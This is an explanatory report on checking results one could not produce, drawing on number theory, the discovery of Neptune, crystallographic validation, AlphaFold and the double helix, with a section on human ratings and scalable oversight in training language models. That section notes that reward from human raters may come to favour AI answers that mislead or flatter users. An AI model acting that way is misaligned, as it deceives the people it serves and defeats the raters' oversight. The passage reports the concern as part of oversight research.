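# Can humans verify results they lack the capacity to produce?

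## What it means to check a result one could not produce

Verification is a procedure that gives good grounds for accepting a correct result and rejecting an incorrect one. People depend on it whenever they get an answer from a person or machine that they could not have worked out themselves. Some of these answers take a minute to check, but others take as much skill and equipment to check as they did to find. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train AI systems partly on people's judgements of their output, which now includes work that the people judging it could not have written.

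Number theory has some of the clearest examples. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1 that he took to be prime, including 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. More than two centuries later Édouard Lucas devised a test for such numbers and announced that this one appeared to be composite, a product of smaller numbers. His test did not reveal those smaller numbers. Frank Nelson Cole, a professor at Columbia University, found them, and *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (Cole, 1903) gives the factorisation as 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

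The mathematician Eric Temple Bell later reported that Cole said the search took him three years of Sundays. Cole knew from theory that any factor must leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 when divided by 1,608, and he searched the first sixteen million natural numbers without finding one. He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², which would give the factors x − y and x + y. Conditions on the remainders of x led him to the series 1,323,536,760n + 1,160,932,384, and testing with a few more primes left n = 287, so x is 381,015,982,504 and y is 380,822,274,783.

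A reader can check the answer without any of this by doing one long multiplication, which takes a few minutes with a pencil. The multiplication shows only that the two numbers are factors. Cole also took both to be prime, and to check that, a sceptic would have to test the larger one for divisors up to about 873,000 or rely on Cole's earlier sift.

In astronomy, checking a result usually requires an observation. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from every orbit that astronomers had computed for it. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and used the deviations to calculate where that planet should be. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, counts seven unknowns in the problem, including the new planet's mass and period and the orbit that Uranus would have followed undisturbed. Le Verrier worked on the problem in three papers between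 November 1845 and August 1846, then wrote to Johann Gottfried Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, asking him to search for the planet.

Le Verrier's letter, which *That Star Is Not on the Map* (Krajnović, 2021) reproduces in full, arrived on 23 September 1846. Galle went to the telescope that night with a student, Heinrich Louis d'Arrest. For about an hour they looked for an object with a visible disc, as Le Verrier had advised, and Galle was ready to give up. Then d'Arrest remembered a new star chart among the director's papers. Galle called out the stars he saw while d'Arrest checked each against the chart, and they soon came to one that was not on it. By the following night it had moved about a minute of arc, as a planet, unlike a star, would. It lay roughly one degree from where Le Verrier had calculated it would be.

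### Producers, checkers and specifications

In this report, the producer is the person, team or machine that finds a result, and the checker is the person, team or machine that decides whether to accept it. A specification is a statement of what a result must satisfy to count as correct. Cole's result has a short and complete specification, which is two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2⁶⁷ − 1. Galle had a less precise one, which was an object near a stated position, missing from the chart and moving against the stars.

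A checker can err by accepting a wrong result, which is called a false acceptance, or by rejecting a correct one. Schoolchildren once learned to test a multiplication by adding up the digits of each number until a single digit remained. Both of Cole's factors reduce to 1, and so does their product, 2⁶⁷ − 1, as it should because 1 × 1 = 1. But swapping two digits in one of the factors leaves its digit sum unchanged, so anyone using only this test would miss that mistake.

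A false rejection occurs when the checker rejects a correct result. James Challis, director of the Cambridge Observatory, came close to this with the prediction of Neptune. He began searching for the planet in July 1846 and recorded it on 4 and 12 August. To test his method, he compared the two nights' lists star by star, but stopped at number 39, satisfied that the method worked. Neptune was number 49, as Krajnović relates. Challis never announced that the prediction had failed, but he overlooked the evidence in his logbook that it was right.

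The specification also limits what an acceptance covers. Galle's observation confirmed the planet's position but not Le Verrier's orbit, which was badly wrong. Le Verrier had put the planet at an average of 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, with a period of 217 years, where the true figures are 30 and 165. His estimate of its mass was about twice the real value. When the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce learned of the discrepancy, he called the discovery a "happy accident". That seems too harsh, because Le Verrier's orbit was elongated and ran close to the real one in the years around 1846, so the calculation was sound for Galle's purpose. But anyone who accepted the whole orbit because the planet turned up would still have made a false acceptance.

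### Four ways of being unable to produce a result

"Could not have produced it" covers several conditions, and they do different things to a person's ability to check.

People who could not have produced a result because they lacked the idea behind it can often still check it. Someone who would never have thought of factoring a number by using a difference of squares can still multiply the factors, and biologists who had not imagined the double helix could test it once they had a description. Lacking the idea matters more when the evidence fits more than one answer, because a checker who could not think of the right answer may be equally unable to think of its rivals. Astronomers had many possible explanations for why Uranus deviated from its predicted orbit, including faulty old observations, a collision with a comet, a resisting medium, a massive unseen moon and a change in the law of gravity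 at great distances. Le Verrier argued against these before he settled on an unseen planet. He later reasoned in the same way about Mercury, whose orbit also deviated from prediction, and inferred another planet close to the Sun. An amateur reported seeing this planet in 1859, and it became known as Vulcan, but it did not exist. The correct explanation was Einstein's theory of gravity, which nobody could have weighed against Vulcan until 1915.

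A missing instrument is a harder obstacle. Le Verrier could calculate but needed other people's telescopes, and a checker without the right instrument has to find some consequence of the result that they can observe with what they already have. If only one kind of instrument can detect the thing, the checker must build or borrow another of that kind, which may have the same faults. Owning the instrument does not guarantee a good check either, since Challis had an excellent telescope and still missed the planet. Galle, who found it, told Le Verrier that the search had been easy mainly because of the star chart, which another astronomer, Carl Bremiker, had drawn without Le Verrier's planet in mind.

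Time and computing power differ from the other limits because a shortage of them may be temporary. According to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*, a computer now finds Cole's factors in a few seconds. While the shortage lasts, how easily someone can check a result depends on what the producer hands over. Cole handed over two numbers that anyone could multiply, so even a person without the means to find them could check them easily. Lucas handed over the outcome of a long calculation, and a reader had no obvious way to confirm it except by doing a calculation of similar length, so a person without the means to do that could hardly check it at all.

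Finally, a checker may have a result, perhaps with all its working, but not understand why it holds. Mathematicians may face this with long machine-found arguments. Physicists face it with machine-learning programs that pick out patterns in detector data in ways their designers struggle to explain. Outside tests are still possible. For example, a physicist can compare a program's predictions with new measurements without knowing how the program works. But it is much harder to say under what conditions the predictions will stop being reliable, and the tests most need to cover those conditions. A checker without understanding may also be unable to tell whether the specification is right.

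### Truth, understanding and trust

A person can know that a result is true without understanding why it is true. Galle and d'Arrest knew after two nights that Neptune existed. It took far longer to work out why a calculation with the wrong orbit had given nearly the right position. The French astronomer André Danjon published a comparison of the predicted and actual orbits only in 1946.

Some scientists are content to put understanding second. Malone interviewed physicists for *AI's black box problem* about discoveries that people may not be able to explain. David Sutherland, a theorist at Glasgow, told her that he ranks reproducibility above interpretability. Admir Greljo, a theorist at Basel, thought that people could verify the work of a fully autonomous AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. His suggestion assumes that the checkers, though they lack the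 idea or the understanding, have enough time to repeat the calculations and the instruments to test the predictions. Malone points out that repeating a machine-learning result can require the original model design, training conditions and computing environment as well as the data and code.

Checking a result is also different from trusting whoever reports it. In July 1846, when a colleague asked Carl Friedrich Gauss about Le Verrier's hypothesis, Gauss replied that nobody could judge its weight before examining the calculations. Krajnović takes this to mean only that Gauss had not seen the work, though some historians have read it as scepticism. Airy instead asked Le Verrier whether the theory also accounted for errors in the predicted distance of Uranus from the Sun, and the prompt, clear answer persuaded him to press for a search. He had sent the same question to John Couch Adams, a young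 Cambridge mathematician with a similar prediction, and had heard nothing back. A good answer to such a question is some evidence for the theory, since a false theory might well have failed on the distances. It is also evidence about the person who gives it, which is easy to mistake for evidence about the theory.

An expert's reputation cannot show which of his results are correct. According to Cole, Lucas announced that his calculations indicated both 2⁶⁷ − 1 and 2⁸⁹ − 1 to be composite. In 1911 R. E. Powers proved that 2⁸⁹ − 1 is prime. A reader who trusted Lucas's reputation would have been right about the first number and wrong about the second, with no way to tell which was which. Accepting Cole's factors, by contrast, requires no opinion of Cole. Like Lucas's reputation, Le Verrier's success with Neptune lent weight to his announcement of Vulcan, but it was no evidence that the amateur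 had seen a planet.

### Language models and human ratings

Much of the current interest in these distinctions comes from the way developers train AI systems. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given stretch of text. After developers fit it to a vast quantity of writing, it is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One such model was given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about governors, gambling regulations and plant-breeding treaties. A model with further training gave the name and his dates in office, then stopped.

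Part of that further training uses human ratings, in three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds in the right form. They then show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better, and from these choices they train a second program, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. In the last step the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual formula for the reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and sets

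P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to choose either, and if answer A leads by 2 points, about 88 per cent of raters should choose it. The score measures how well an answer does with raters, so correctness affects it only to the extent that raters can recognise correctness and care about it. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

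The method relies on the same asymmetry as Cole's factorisation. Lambert writes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. But developers turned to human ratings mainly for tasks that are hard to specify, such as being helpful or striking the right tone, and raters can't check these with a calculation like Cole's multiplication. For mathematics and some other subjects, developers can instead have a program check the final answer and reward the model directly. A long piece of medical or legal advice can't be checked this way, so raters have to judge it by how it reads and by what they happen to know. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) says that once AI systems surpass people's ability to evaluate them, training may reward answers that look good on the surface, including ones that mislead or flatter the user.

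Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to make a limited amount of human supervision go further. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were using it for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies it to systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. The first usage concerns a shortage of raters' time, while the later two concern a shortage of ability, which can mean that people are unable to find an answer or that they are unable to check one. Computers, for example, outperform people at factoring, but people can still check the factors they find.

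People may also be able to check a result only partially. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that no single expert can do, and uses experts who can at least identify an answer as wrong. Suppose a question has four options and an expert strikes out one of the three wrong ones at random. A system that answers wrongly will have chosen the struck-out option a third of the time, so its error rate can be estimated as three times the share of its answers that were struck out, even though nobody involved knew the right answers. This estimate applies to the system's answers over many questions and does not establish whether any particular answer is correct.

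*Comprehension Audits* reports no known documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol from this research tradition in production.

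## How X-ray crystallographers check a proposed structure

Cole's readers could confirm his factors in minutes, although finding them had taken him years. Checking is also much faster than finding the answer in X-ray crystallography, the main technique for working out how atoms are arranged in a molecule, but here the checker compares the answer with measurements. Working back from the measurements to a structure can take a laboratory years, whereas a computer can work out in seconds what measurements a proposed structure should have produced. This method, called forward calculation, involves computing what people would observe if a proposed answer were true, then comparing it with what they did observe.

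### From crystal to spots

A crystal consists of a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in three directions. The crystallographer puts the crystal in a narrow beam of X-rays, whose wavelength is close to the distance between neighbouring atoms, and every atom scatters a little of the beam. The waves from the many cells arrive out of step and cancel in most directions, but in a few they arrive in step, reinforce one another and make a spot on the detector. The crystallographer records each spot's position and its brightness, called its intensity.

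The positions of the spots depend on the size and shape of the cell, and their intensities depend on where the atoms sit inside it. Each spot has a label h, made up of three whole numbers. As *A deep learning solution for crystallographic structure determination* explains, the wave behind each spot depends on the places and scattering strengths of all the atoms in the cell:

F(h) = Σ fⱼ exp(2πi h·xⱼ)

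Here xⱼ is the position of atom j, in fractions of the cell's edges, and fⱼ is how strongly the atom scatters X-rays. The exponential stands for an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on the atom's position. Stretching each atom's arrow by fⱼ and laying the arrows end to end gives F(h), the structure factor, which is the arrow from the start of the first to the tip of the last. The length of this arrow is the wave's amplitude, |F(h)|, and its direction is the phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which the wave arrives.

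The intensity of a spot is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so taking the square root recovers the amplitude. But the detector does not record the phase, and a crystallographer needs both to draw a map of the electron density, the cloud of electrons in which atoms appear as peaks. In *Introduction to phasing*, Taylor (2010) uses Kevin Cowtan's pictures of a duck and a cat to show how much the phases matter. A map calculated from the duck's amplitudes and the cat's phases looks like the cat.

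According to Taylor, every method of recovering the phases relies on some prior knowledge of the structure. For small molecules it can be enough to know that electron density is never negative and gathers into separate atoms, but for proteins this needs unusually fine data. Crystallographers working on larger proteins soak the crystal in a compound of mercury or another heavy element and measure how the intensities change, or they start from the known structure of a similar protein. Hendrickson (2023) notes in *Facing the phase problem* that the measurements often outnumber the unknowns many times over. But the equations are nonlinear, so a computer can find the structure only from a starting model that is already close to it.

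A checker can skip all of this. The proposed structure supplies every xⱼ and fⱼ, so the checker can use the formula to calculate the amplitudes directly, along with the phases that the detector did not record. The checker needs the producer's measured intensities, but no crystal or X-ray source.

### Comparing calculated with measured amplitudes

The usual measure of agreement is the R factor:

R = Σ||F_obs| − |F_calc|| / Σ|F_obs|

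F_obs is the structure factor for a measured spot, and F_calc is the one calculated from the model. The formula adds up the differences between their amplitudes over all the spots and divides by the total measured amplitude, so a perfect fit gives 0.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose a crystal's cell is a line of length 1 holding two identical atoms, each with f = 1, whose true positions are 0 and 1/4. The atom at 0 contributes an arrow that points the same way for every spot. For spot 1, the other atom's arrow is at right angles to it, so their sum has length √2, or about 1.41. For spot 2, the arrows point in opposite directions and cancel. For spot 3, they are at right angles again, and for spot 4 they line up and their sum has length 2.

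| | Atoms at 0 and 1/4 (true) | Atoms at 0 and 1/2 (rival) | Atoms at 0 and 3/4 (mirror image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude, h = 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Amplitude, h = 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Amplitude, h = 3 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Amplitude, h = 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R factor | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the rival, the differences are 1.41, 2, 1.41 and 0, which add up to 4.83. The measured amplitudes also add up to 4.83, so R is 1 and a checker would reject the rival. If the checker had used only spot 4, the rival would have fit perfectly.

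The mirror image also fits all four spots perfectly. In one dimension it is the same structure, because sliding it by a quarter of the cell puts its atoms back at 0 and 1/4. In three dimensions, a molecule and its mirror image can differ as a left glove differs from a right one. Living things build proteins from amino acids of one handedness, so a mirror-image model of a protein would be wrong, but with ordinary data its R factor would be exactly as good as the correct model's.

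### Different structures with identical intensities

Squaring the amplitude shows where the ambiguity comes from:

|F(h)|² = Σⱼ Σₖ fⱼ fₖ exp(2πi h·(xⱼ − xₖ))

This formula depends only on the differences between atomic positions. Two arrangements of identical atoms therefore give the same intensities whenever they have the same list of separations, even if no shift or reflection turns one into the other. The crystallographer A. L. Patterson called such arrangements homometric, meaning "same distance". *Homometry in the light of coherent beams* (2013) repeats one of his examples, in which the cell is eight units long and the atoms lie at 0, 3, 4 and 5 in one crystal and at 0, 4, 5 and 7 in the other. Shifting the atoms along the repeating cell puts them at 0, 1, 2 and 5 in the first crystal and at 0, 1, 3 and 4 in the second.

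If distances are measured the shorter way round the repeat, both sets have two pairs of atoms one unit apart, one pair two apart, two pairs three apart and one pair four apart. With f = 1, spots 1 to 8 have intensities of 2, 4, 2, 0, 2, 4, 2 and 16 in both cases. Each set is its own mirror image, so these are two different crystals. If one is the true structure, the other has an R factor of 0, and measuring the spots more accurately would not distinguish them. *Homometric Point Sets and Inverse Problems* (2008) makes the same point about infinite patterns measured perfectly. *Homometric subsets of ℤₙ with cardinality 5* (2024) classifies the cases with five atoms and finds a family of triples in which all three sets have the same intensities.

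Several structures can produce the same set of intensities, whereas Cole's product had only one pair of prime factors. When this happens, a checker needs more information to tell the structures apart. Patterson thought that a second kind of atom would often be enough, and the calculations in *Finite alphabet phase retrieval* (2023) support him. Proteins contain several kinds of atom, and chemistry dictates the distances between bonded ones, so two plausible protein structures are unlikely to produce the same intensities. Measuring the faint fringes between the spots, which a sufficiently coherent beam reveals, may also help. *Homometry in the light of coherent beams* shows that these fringes could in theory distinguish Patterson's two crystals. The same method fails for the sets {0, 1, 4, 10, 12, 17} and {0, 1, 8, 11, 13, 17}, which share all their distances even when they aren't repeated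 as in a crystal.

### Good fits to wrong structures

Protein crystallographers have had trouble with overfitting, in which a model is fitted to the noise in the data. Their data are weak and noisy, and their models contain thousands of adjustable numbers. In refinement, a program shifts the atoms of a model little by little to improve its agreement with the data. A low R factor at the end, which indicates close agreement, may mean that the structure is right, or only that the program had enough freedom to fit the noise.

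*Validation of protein crystal structures* (Kleywegt, 2006) lists ways to lower the R factor of almost any model. A crystallographer can discard the measurements that disagree with it, add water molecules or let parts of it occupy several positions at once. Kleywegt and his colleague Alwyn Jones tried this on a model they had deliberately built backwards, with the protein chain running the wrong way through the density. By the usual statistics, it looked better than a carefully refined correct model. A Los Angeles group had unintentionally built part of the tobacco enzyme RuBisCO essentially backwards, while a group in Uppsala built the same part correctly (Kleywegt, 2009, *On vital aid*). In those years, many crystallographers took an R factor below 0.25 as a sign that a model was essentially right.

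Axel Brünger proposed a remedy in *Free R value* (1992). The crystallographer keeps a random sample of the spots out of refinement, so the program never fits them. The free R factor is the R factor calculated from that sample alone. Fitting the noise in the other spots doesn't improve the model's fit to the sample, so an overfitted model will have a low R factor and a noticeably higher free one. Brünger later advised caution about any model with a free R factor above 0.40. According to *PDB_REDO*, many crystallographers did not use the test until the mid-1990s. *Free kick instead of cross-validation in maximum-likelihood refinement of macromolecular crystal structures* reports that the sample has since shrunk from 10 per cent or more of the spots to 5 per cent or less.

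The held-out spots are independent of the fitting, but they come from the same crystal and detector as the spots used for fitting, and the same software processes both sets before refinement begins.

Crystallographers also check whether a model makes chemical sense. Kleywegt separates "weak" tests from "strong" ones. Bond lengths are a weak test because refinement programs push them towards standard values, so normal lengths in the finished model show only that the program worked. A strong test uses information that wasn't used to build the model. The best known is the Ramachandran plot, which shows two twist angles at each amino acid along the chain. Most combinations of these angles would make atoms collide, and refinement programs usually don't push the angles towards standard values. If many amino acids have improbable angles, something is probably wrong with the model, though a few of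 those angles may be real.

To find out whether an oddity in the model is genuine, the crystallographer has to look at the density map. But the phases used to draw the map may have come from the model, in which case the map will tend to resemble the model whether or not the model is right. Kleywegt therefore recommends maps that depend on the model as little as possible, such as those with phases measured from heavy atoms.

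### The Chang retractions

Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute had experimental phases but still got five structures wrong. The structures, published between 2001 and 2005, were of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry molecules across bacterial membranes. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, reconstructs what happened.

Diffraction spots h and −h normally have equal intensities. Heavy atoms can make them differ slightly, and the sign of the difference depends on the molecule's handedness. A program written in Chang's laboratory swapped the two measurements, which reversed the sign. Crystallographers then locate the heavy atoms, but two mirror-image arrangements always fit equally well, so they try both and keep the one that gives a readable map. With the sign reversed, the wrong arrangement gives the readable map, and that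 map is a mirror image of the true structure.

Jeffrey repeated the error on purpose with good data from two other proteins. The standard quality scores hardly changed. In one case, a correlation went from 73.5 to 73.6 per cent. The mistake would have been easy to notice at high resolution, because protein helices would have twisted the wrong way. But the first MsbA structure had a resolution of 4.5 ångströms (an ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), about three times the length of a bond between carbon atoms. Which way a helix turns is very difficult to see at that resolution.

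Chang's group then built a protein of normal handedness into the mirror-image map. It could not fit properly, and the free R factor was 45 per cent, at the top of the range for published structures of similar resolution. The group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and refined 16 slightly different copies of the model together. The free R factor fell to 38 per cent, but the ordinary R factor fell further, from 38 to 27 per cent, and the widening gap was a sign of overfitting. The group also weakened the free R factor as a check by choosing the held-out spots at random. Because the crystal contained several near-identical copies of the protein, those spots were partly predictable from spots that the program had fitted. For some of the structures, the group also left out the weakest data.

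These choices undid much of the value of the free R factor. Jeffrey compares the wrong structures with the corrected ones that the group later published, and in three of the four comparisons the wrong one has the lower free R factor. For one form of MsbA, at the same resolution, the figures are 33 per cent for the wrong structure and 36 for the right one. Part of MsbA resembles a protein whose structure was already known, but comparing the two did not expose the error either, because the wrong model of this form matched that protein more closely than the right model does. Jeffrey suggests that this was because the model's builders knew of the resemblance. If so, the match was not independent evidence that the model was right.

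People outside the laboratory could do little to check the structures. For the first structure, the group deposited the position of only one atom per amino acid in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such structures, and it deposited experimental data for only one of the five, as Kleywegt notes. Without the data, nobody else could run the forward calculation. Some biologists had doubts because the structures did not fit well with biochemical results or with related proteins. One told the magazine The Scientist (*Retracted structures*) that his or her group "knew it was wrong but couldn't prove why". By then other researchers had cited the five papers more than 720 times.

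The proof came in 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published the structure of a related transporter that disagreed with Chang's. They had also used X-ray crystallography, but had not processed their data with Chang's program. Chang's group found the fault, began retracting papers that year and eventually withdrew all five. Chang told Gawrylewski of The Scientist that he had not questioned how the software interpreted the data at the time and now checked it constantly. Since February 2008 the Protein Data Bank has required depositors to supply their experimental data along with the model, so anyone can now repeat the comparison.

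### Testing structures predicted by AI

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind trained the program on the Protein Data Bank, and the public AlphaFold database now holds more than 200 million predictions. AlphaFold uses no diffraction data from the protein whose structure it predicts, so if someone later crystallises that protein, every diffraction spot can serve as a held-out measurement for testing the prediction.

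The early evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy came from CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so no competitor can adjust a prediction to fit the answer. Competing groups send in predictions, and assessors compare them with the experimental structures. *AlphaFold two years on* dates the first evidence to the 2020 contest, after which the assessors rated the best predictions as competitive with good experiments.

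Experimental models contain errors too, often where the density is blurred, and some researchers argued that where AlphaFold disagreed with a deposited structure, AlphaFold might be right. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. They compared the predictions and the deposited models with 102 high-quality density maps, which they had calculated from the measured intensities without using the deposited models. The phases had started from AlphaFold's predictions, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold. Even so, the deposited models matched the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions.

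Much of the shortfall came from long-range distortion, in which each part of a protein was about right but the parts were slightly out of place relative to one another. When Terwilliger and colleagues corrected for this, the average correlation rose only to 0.67. They also checked the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain and often carry out the protein's chemistry. Of the side chains that AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence, 20 per cent differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7 per cent clearly contradicted the map. The true error rate probably lies between these figures. Of the amino acids that the original papers had singled out for discussion, mostly because of their function, 7 per cent clearly contradicted the map.

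AlphaFold gives each amino acid an informative confidence score out of 100. The table gives the results for one main-chain carbon atom in each amino acid. Its last row compares pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in differently packed crystals, as a guide to how much disagreement is normal.

| | Median distance from the deposited structure | Share more than 2 Å away |
|---|---|---|
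| AlphaFold, score above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| AlphaFold, score 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| AlphaFold, score 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Same protein, different crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Of the amino acids scoring below 70, 77 per cent were more than 2 Å away. These proteins were also easier than most for AlphaFold, with 86 per cent of their amino acids scoring above 90, compared with 36 per cent across all human proteins. However, many low-scoring stretches probably have no fixed shape to predict.

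Whether such errors matter depends on what the user wants to know. Paul Adams, one of the researchers, says in Berkeley Lab's *When is AI alone adequate for answering scientific questions?* that the predictions are very useful for comparing the overall shapes of proteins to study their evolution. But he thinks nothing replaces experimental data for working out how a drug molecule fits into a protein. These uses correspond to two specifications, in the sense used earlier, and the same prediction may meet one but not the other.

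Predictions have also made the experiments easier. A good guess at the structure supplies approximate phases, which crystallographers used to struggle to get. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a trial on 215 recent crystal structures whose phases had originally required heavy atoms or similar methods. Starting from AlphaFold's predictions worked for 208 of them. The measured intensities then help correct the prediction. In *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, alternating between prediction and rebuilding against the data reduced the typical distance to the deposited structure from 1.0 Å to 0.7 Å.

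Most scientists who use AlphaFold's structures skip that step and take them at face value, according to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a 2025 philosophy paper. It observes that testing every prediction would be impractical and would defeat the purpose of having them, and it defends the view that the predictions can count as scientific knowledge even if no human can grasp the principles behind them. But it assumes that AlphaFold is reliable, and AlphaFold is reliable only on average. An amino acid with a score of 95 is probably in roughly the right place, but about one in ten is not, and the score does not show which ones. The error rates that Terwilliger and colleagues found for an earlier version also do not apply to AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules.

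John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, describes a fair test of such systems in *AI Is Changing Science* (Mihai, 2026), a report on a panel held that summer. He says that people need to know what data a system was trained on, what its developers held back, and whether the test cases resemble the problems scientists will use it for. He also wants tests on data gathered after training, since users apply these systems to proteins that nobody has yet studied. But he said that in tests, AlphaFold predicted proteins with previously unseen folds about as accurately as others.

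## How the double helix was checked

Jumper's advice to test a system on data gathered after its training also applies to structures that people work out by hand, such as the double helix of DNA, the molecule that carries genes. James Watson and Francis Crick, of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, proposed it in April 1953 without having taken any X-ray pictures of DNA. The pictures came from King's College London, where Rosalind Franklin, her student Raymond Gosling and their colleague Maurice Wilkins had spent years making them.

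By then chemists knew that sugars and phosphate groups alternate along a DNA chain, and that each sugar carries a flat group of atoms called a base, which may be adenine, thymine, guanine or cytosine. But nobody knew how many chains a molecule had, whether the bases pointed inwards or outwards, or how the chains folded.

### Analysing pictures and building models

The King's group worked with fibres, in which the long DNA molecules lie roughly parallel but are less orderly than in a single crystal. Klug's *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix* follows Franklin's progress through her notebooks. By controlling the humidity around the fibres, she found that DNA has two forms. The drier A form gives many sharp spots, while the wetter B form gives a simpler pattern with an X in the middle. The best pictures most outsiders had were older ones by William Astbury of Leeds, who had unknowingly photographed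 a mixture of the two forms.

Franklin concentrated on the A form because it offered more data. Gosling later recalled in GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that he and Franklin had the positions and intensities of nearly 100 diffracted beams and saw no need to build models. They calculated a Patterson function, a map of the separations between atoms, which requires the intensities but not the missing phases. In January 1953 Franklin correctly concluded from this map that the A form has two chains running in opposite directions. But the method was slow, and nobody had used it on a repeating cell as large as DNA's. From the spring of 1952 she also suspected, because of an unusual fibre, that the A form might not be a helix.

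Watson and Crick started from the lengths and angles of chemical bonds, which chemists had measured in small molecules. A model built to those measurements could take only certain shapes. Bolinska (2018), in *Synthetic versus analytic approaches to protein and DNA structure determination*, treats each piece of evidence as a constraint that eliminates some candidate structures. On her account, model-builders applied the chemical constraints first and the X-ray pictures afterwards, while Franklin did the reverse.

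Bolinska argues that starting with the chemistry was more promising, because people could be more confident that they were applying it correctly. In 1950 Lawrence Bragg, John Kendrew and Max Perutz considered twenty possible structures for the protein in hair. They wrongly ruled out one close to the correct structure because they read too much into a real measurement, a spot in Astbury's pictures that seemed to require a repeat every 5.1 Å. Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, found the correct structure, the alpha helix, by working from bond lengths and angles.

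Fibre pictures also contain far too little information to locate every atom. Doty (2004), in *The DNA Story, Part III*, says they fall short by orders of magnitude and that model-building supplied the rest. The order in which a builder applies the constraints affects how quickly they find the answer, but a checker can ignore it because a finished model has to satisfy all of them.

### Two models that failed

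Watson heard Franklin describe her results at King's in November 1951. He and Crick then built a model in a week and invited the King's group to see it. The model had three chains, with the phosphates packed together in the middle and the bases on the outside. Phosphates in DNA are negatively charged and repel one another, so Watson and Crick had put positive metal ions among them. Franklin asked where the water was, and they told her there was none.

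Watson had misunderstood Franklin's figures and brought the wrong water content for DNA back to Cambridge. Her notebooks include measurements of how much water DNA takes up, which she made by weighing fibres at different humidities. She had also argued in her talk that the phosphates lay on the outside, with water and sodium ions between neighbouring molecules. She could therefore reject Watson and Crick's model on sight, although she had no structure of her own. Bragg, who ran the Cavendish, told them to leave DNA to King's.

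Pauling made a similar mistake a year later. Hager (1995) recounts in *The Triple Helix* that in late November 1952 Pauling used a pencil and a slide rule to estimate the number of chains from Astbury's pictures and DNA's density, and got three. He too put the phosphates in the middle, where they would not fit, so he distorted them. His colleague Robert Corey calculated that the atoms were still too close together, and Pauling distorted the phosphates again. When someone asked where the sodium ions would go, he had no good answer. He and Corey submitted the paper on December 31, conceding that the structure accounted only "moderately well" for the X-ray data.

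Pauling and Corey's manuscript reached Cambridge around the end of January 1953, and Watson and Crick found a more basic fault within minutes. Pauling had held the three chains together with hydrogen bonds between phosphate groups. A hydrogen bond is a weak attraction between a hydrogen atom on one group and an oxygen or nitrogen atom on another, so the phosphates needed to have hydrogen atoms. But DNA is an acid, so its phosphates give up those hydrogens in water under ordinary conditions. Without them, nothing would hold Pauling's chains together, and the negative charges left behind would push them apart. Watson and Crick checked the chemistry in Pauling's own textbook, *General Chemistry*.

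Franklin independently reached the same verdict. Her *Notes on Pauling and Corey's "Proposed Structure for Nucleic Acids"* listed errors she could identify from her own research, and she later wrote to Pauling to explain them, but did not change his mind. Neither she nor the Cambridge pair had to repeat his calculations, because a model combines many claims, about charges, distances, water and density, and one false claim is enough to refute it. Accepting a model takes more work, because a checker must also ask whether a different model would pass the same tests.

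Pauling had also published the alpha helix even though some data contradicted it. Those data turned out to be misleading, and that success encouraged him to press on when the phosphates would not fit in his DNA model, a problem that looked much the same to him.

### How the King's data reached Cambridge

Watson took a copy of Pauling's manuscript to King's, where Wilkins showed him Franklin's best picture of the B form. Gosling had given Wilkins the picture that month, and Doty says Wilkins assumed he could do as he liked with it. Franklin did not know that Watson had seen it.

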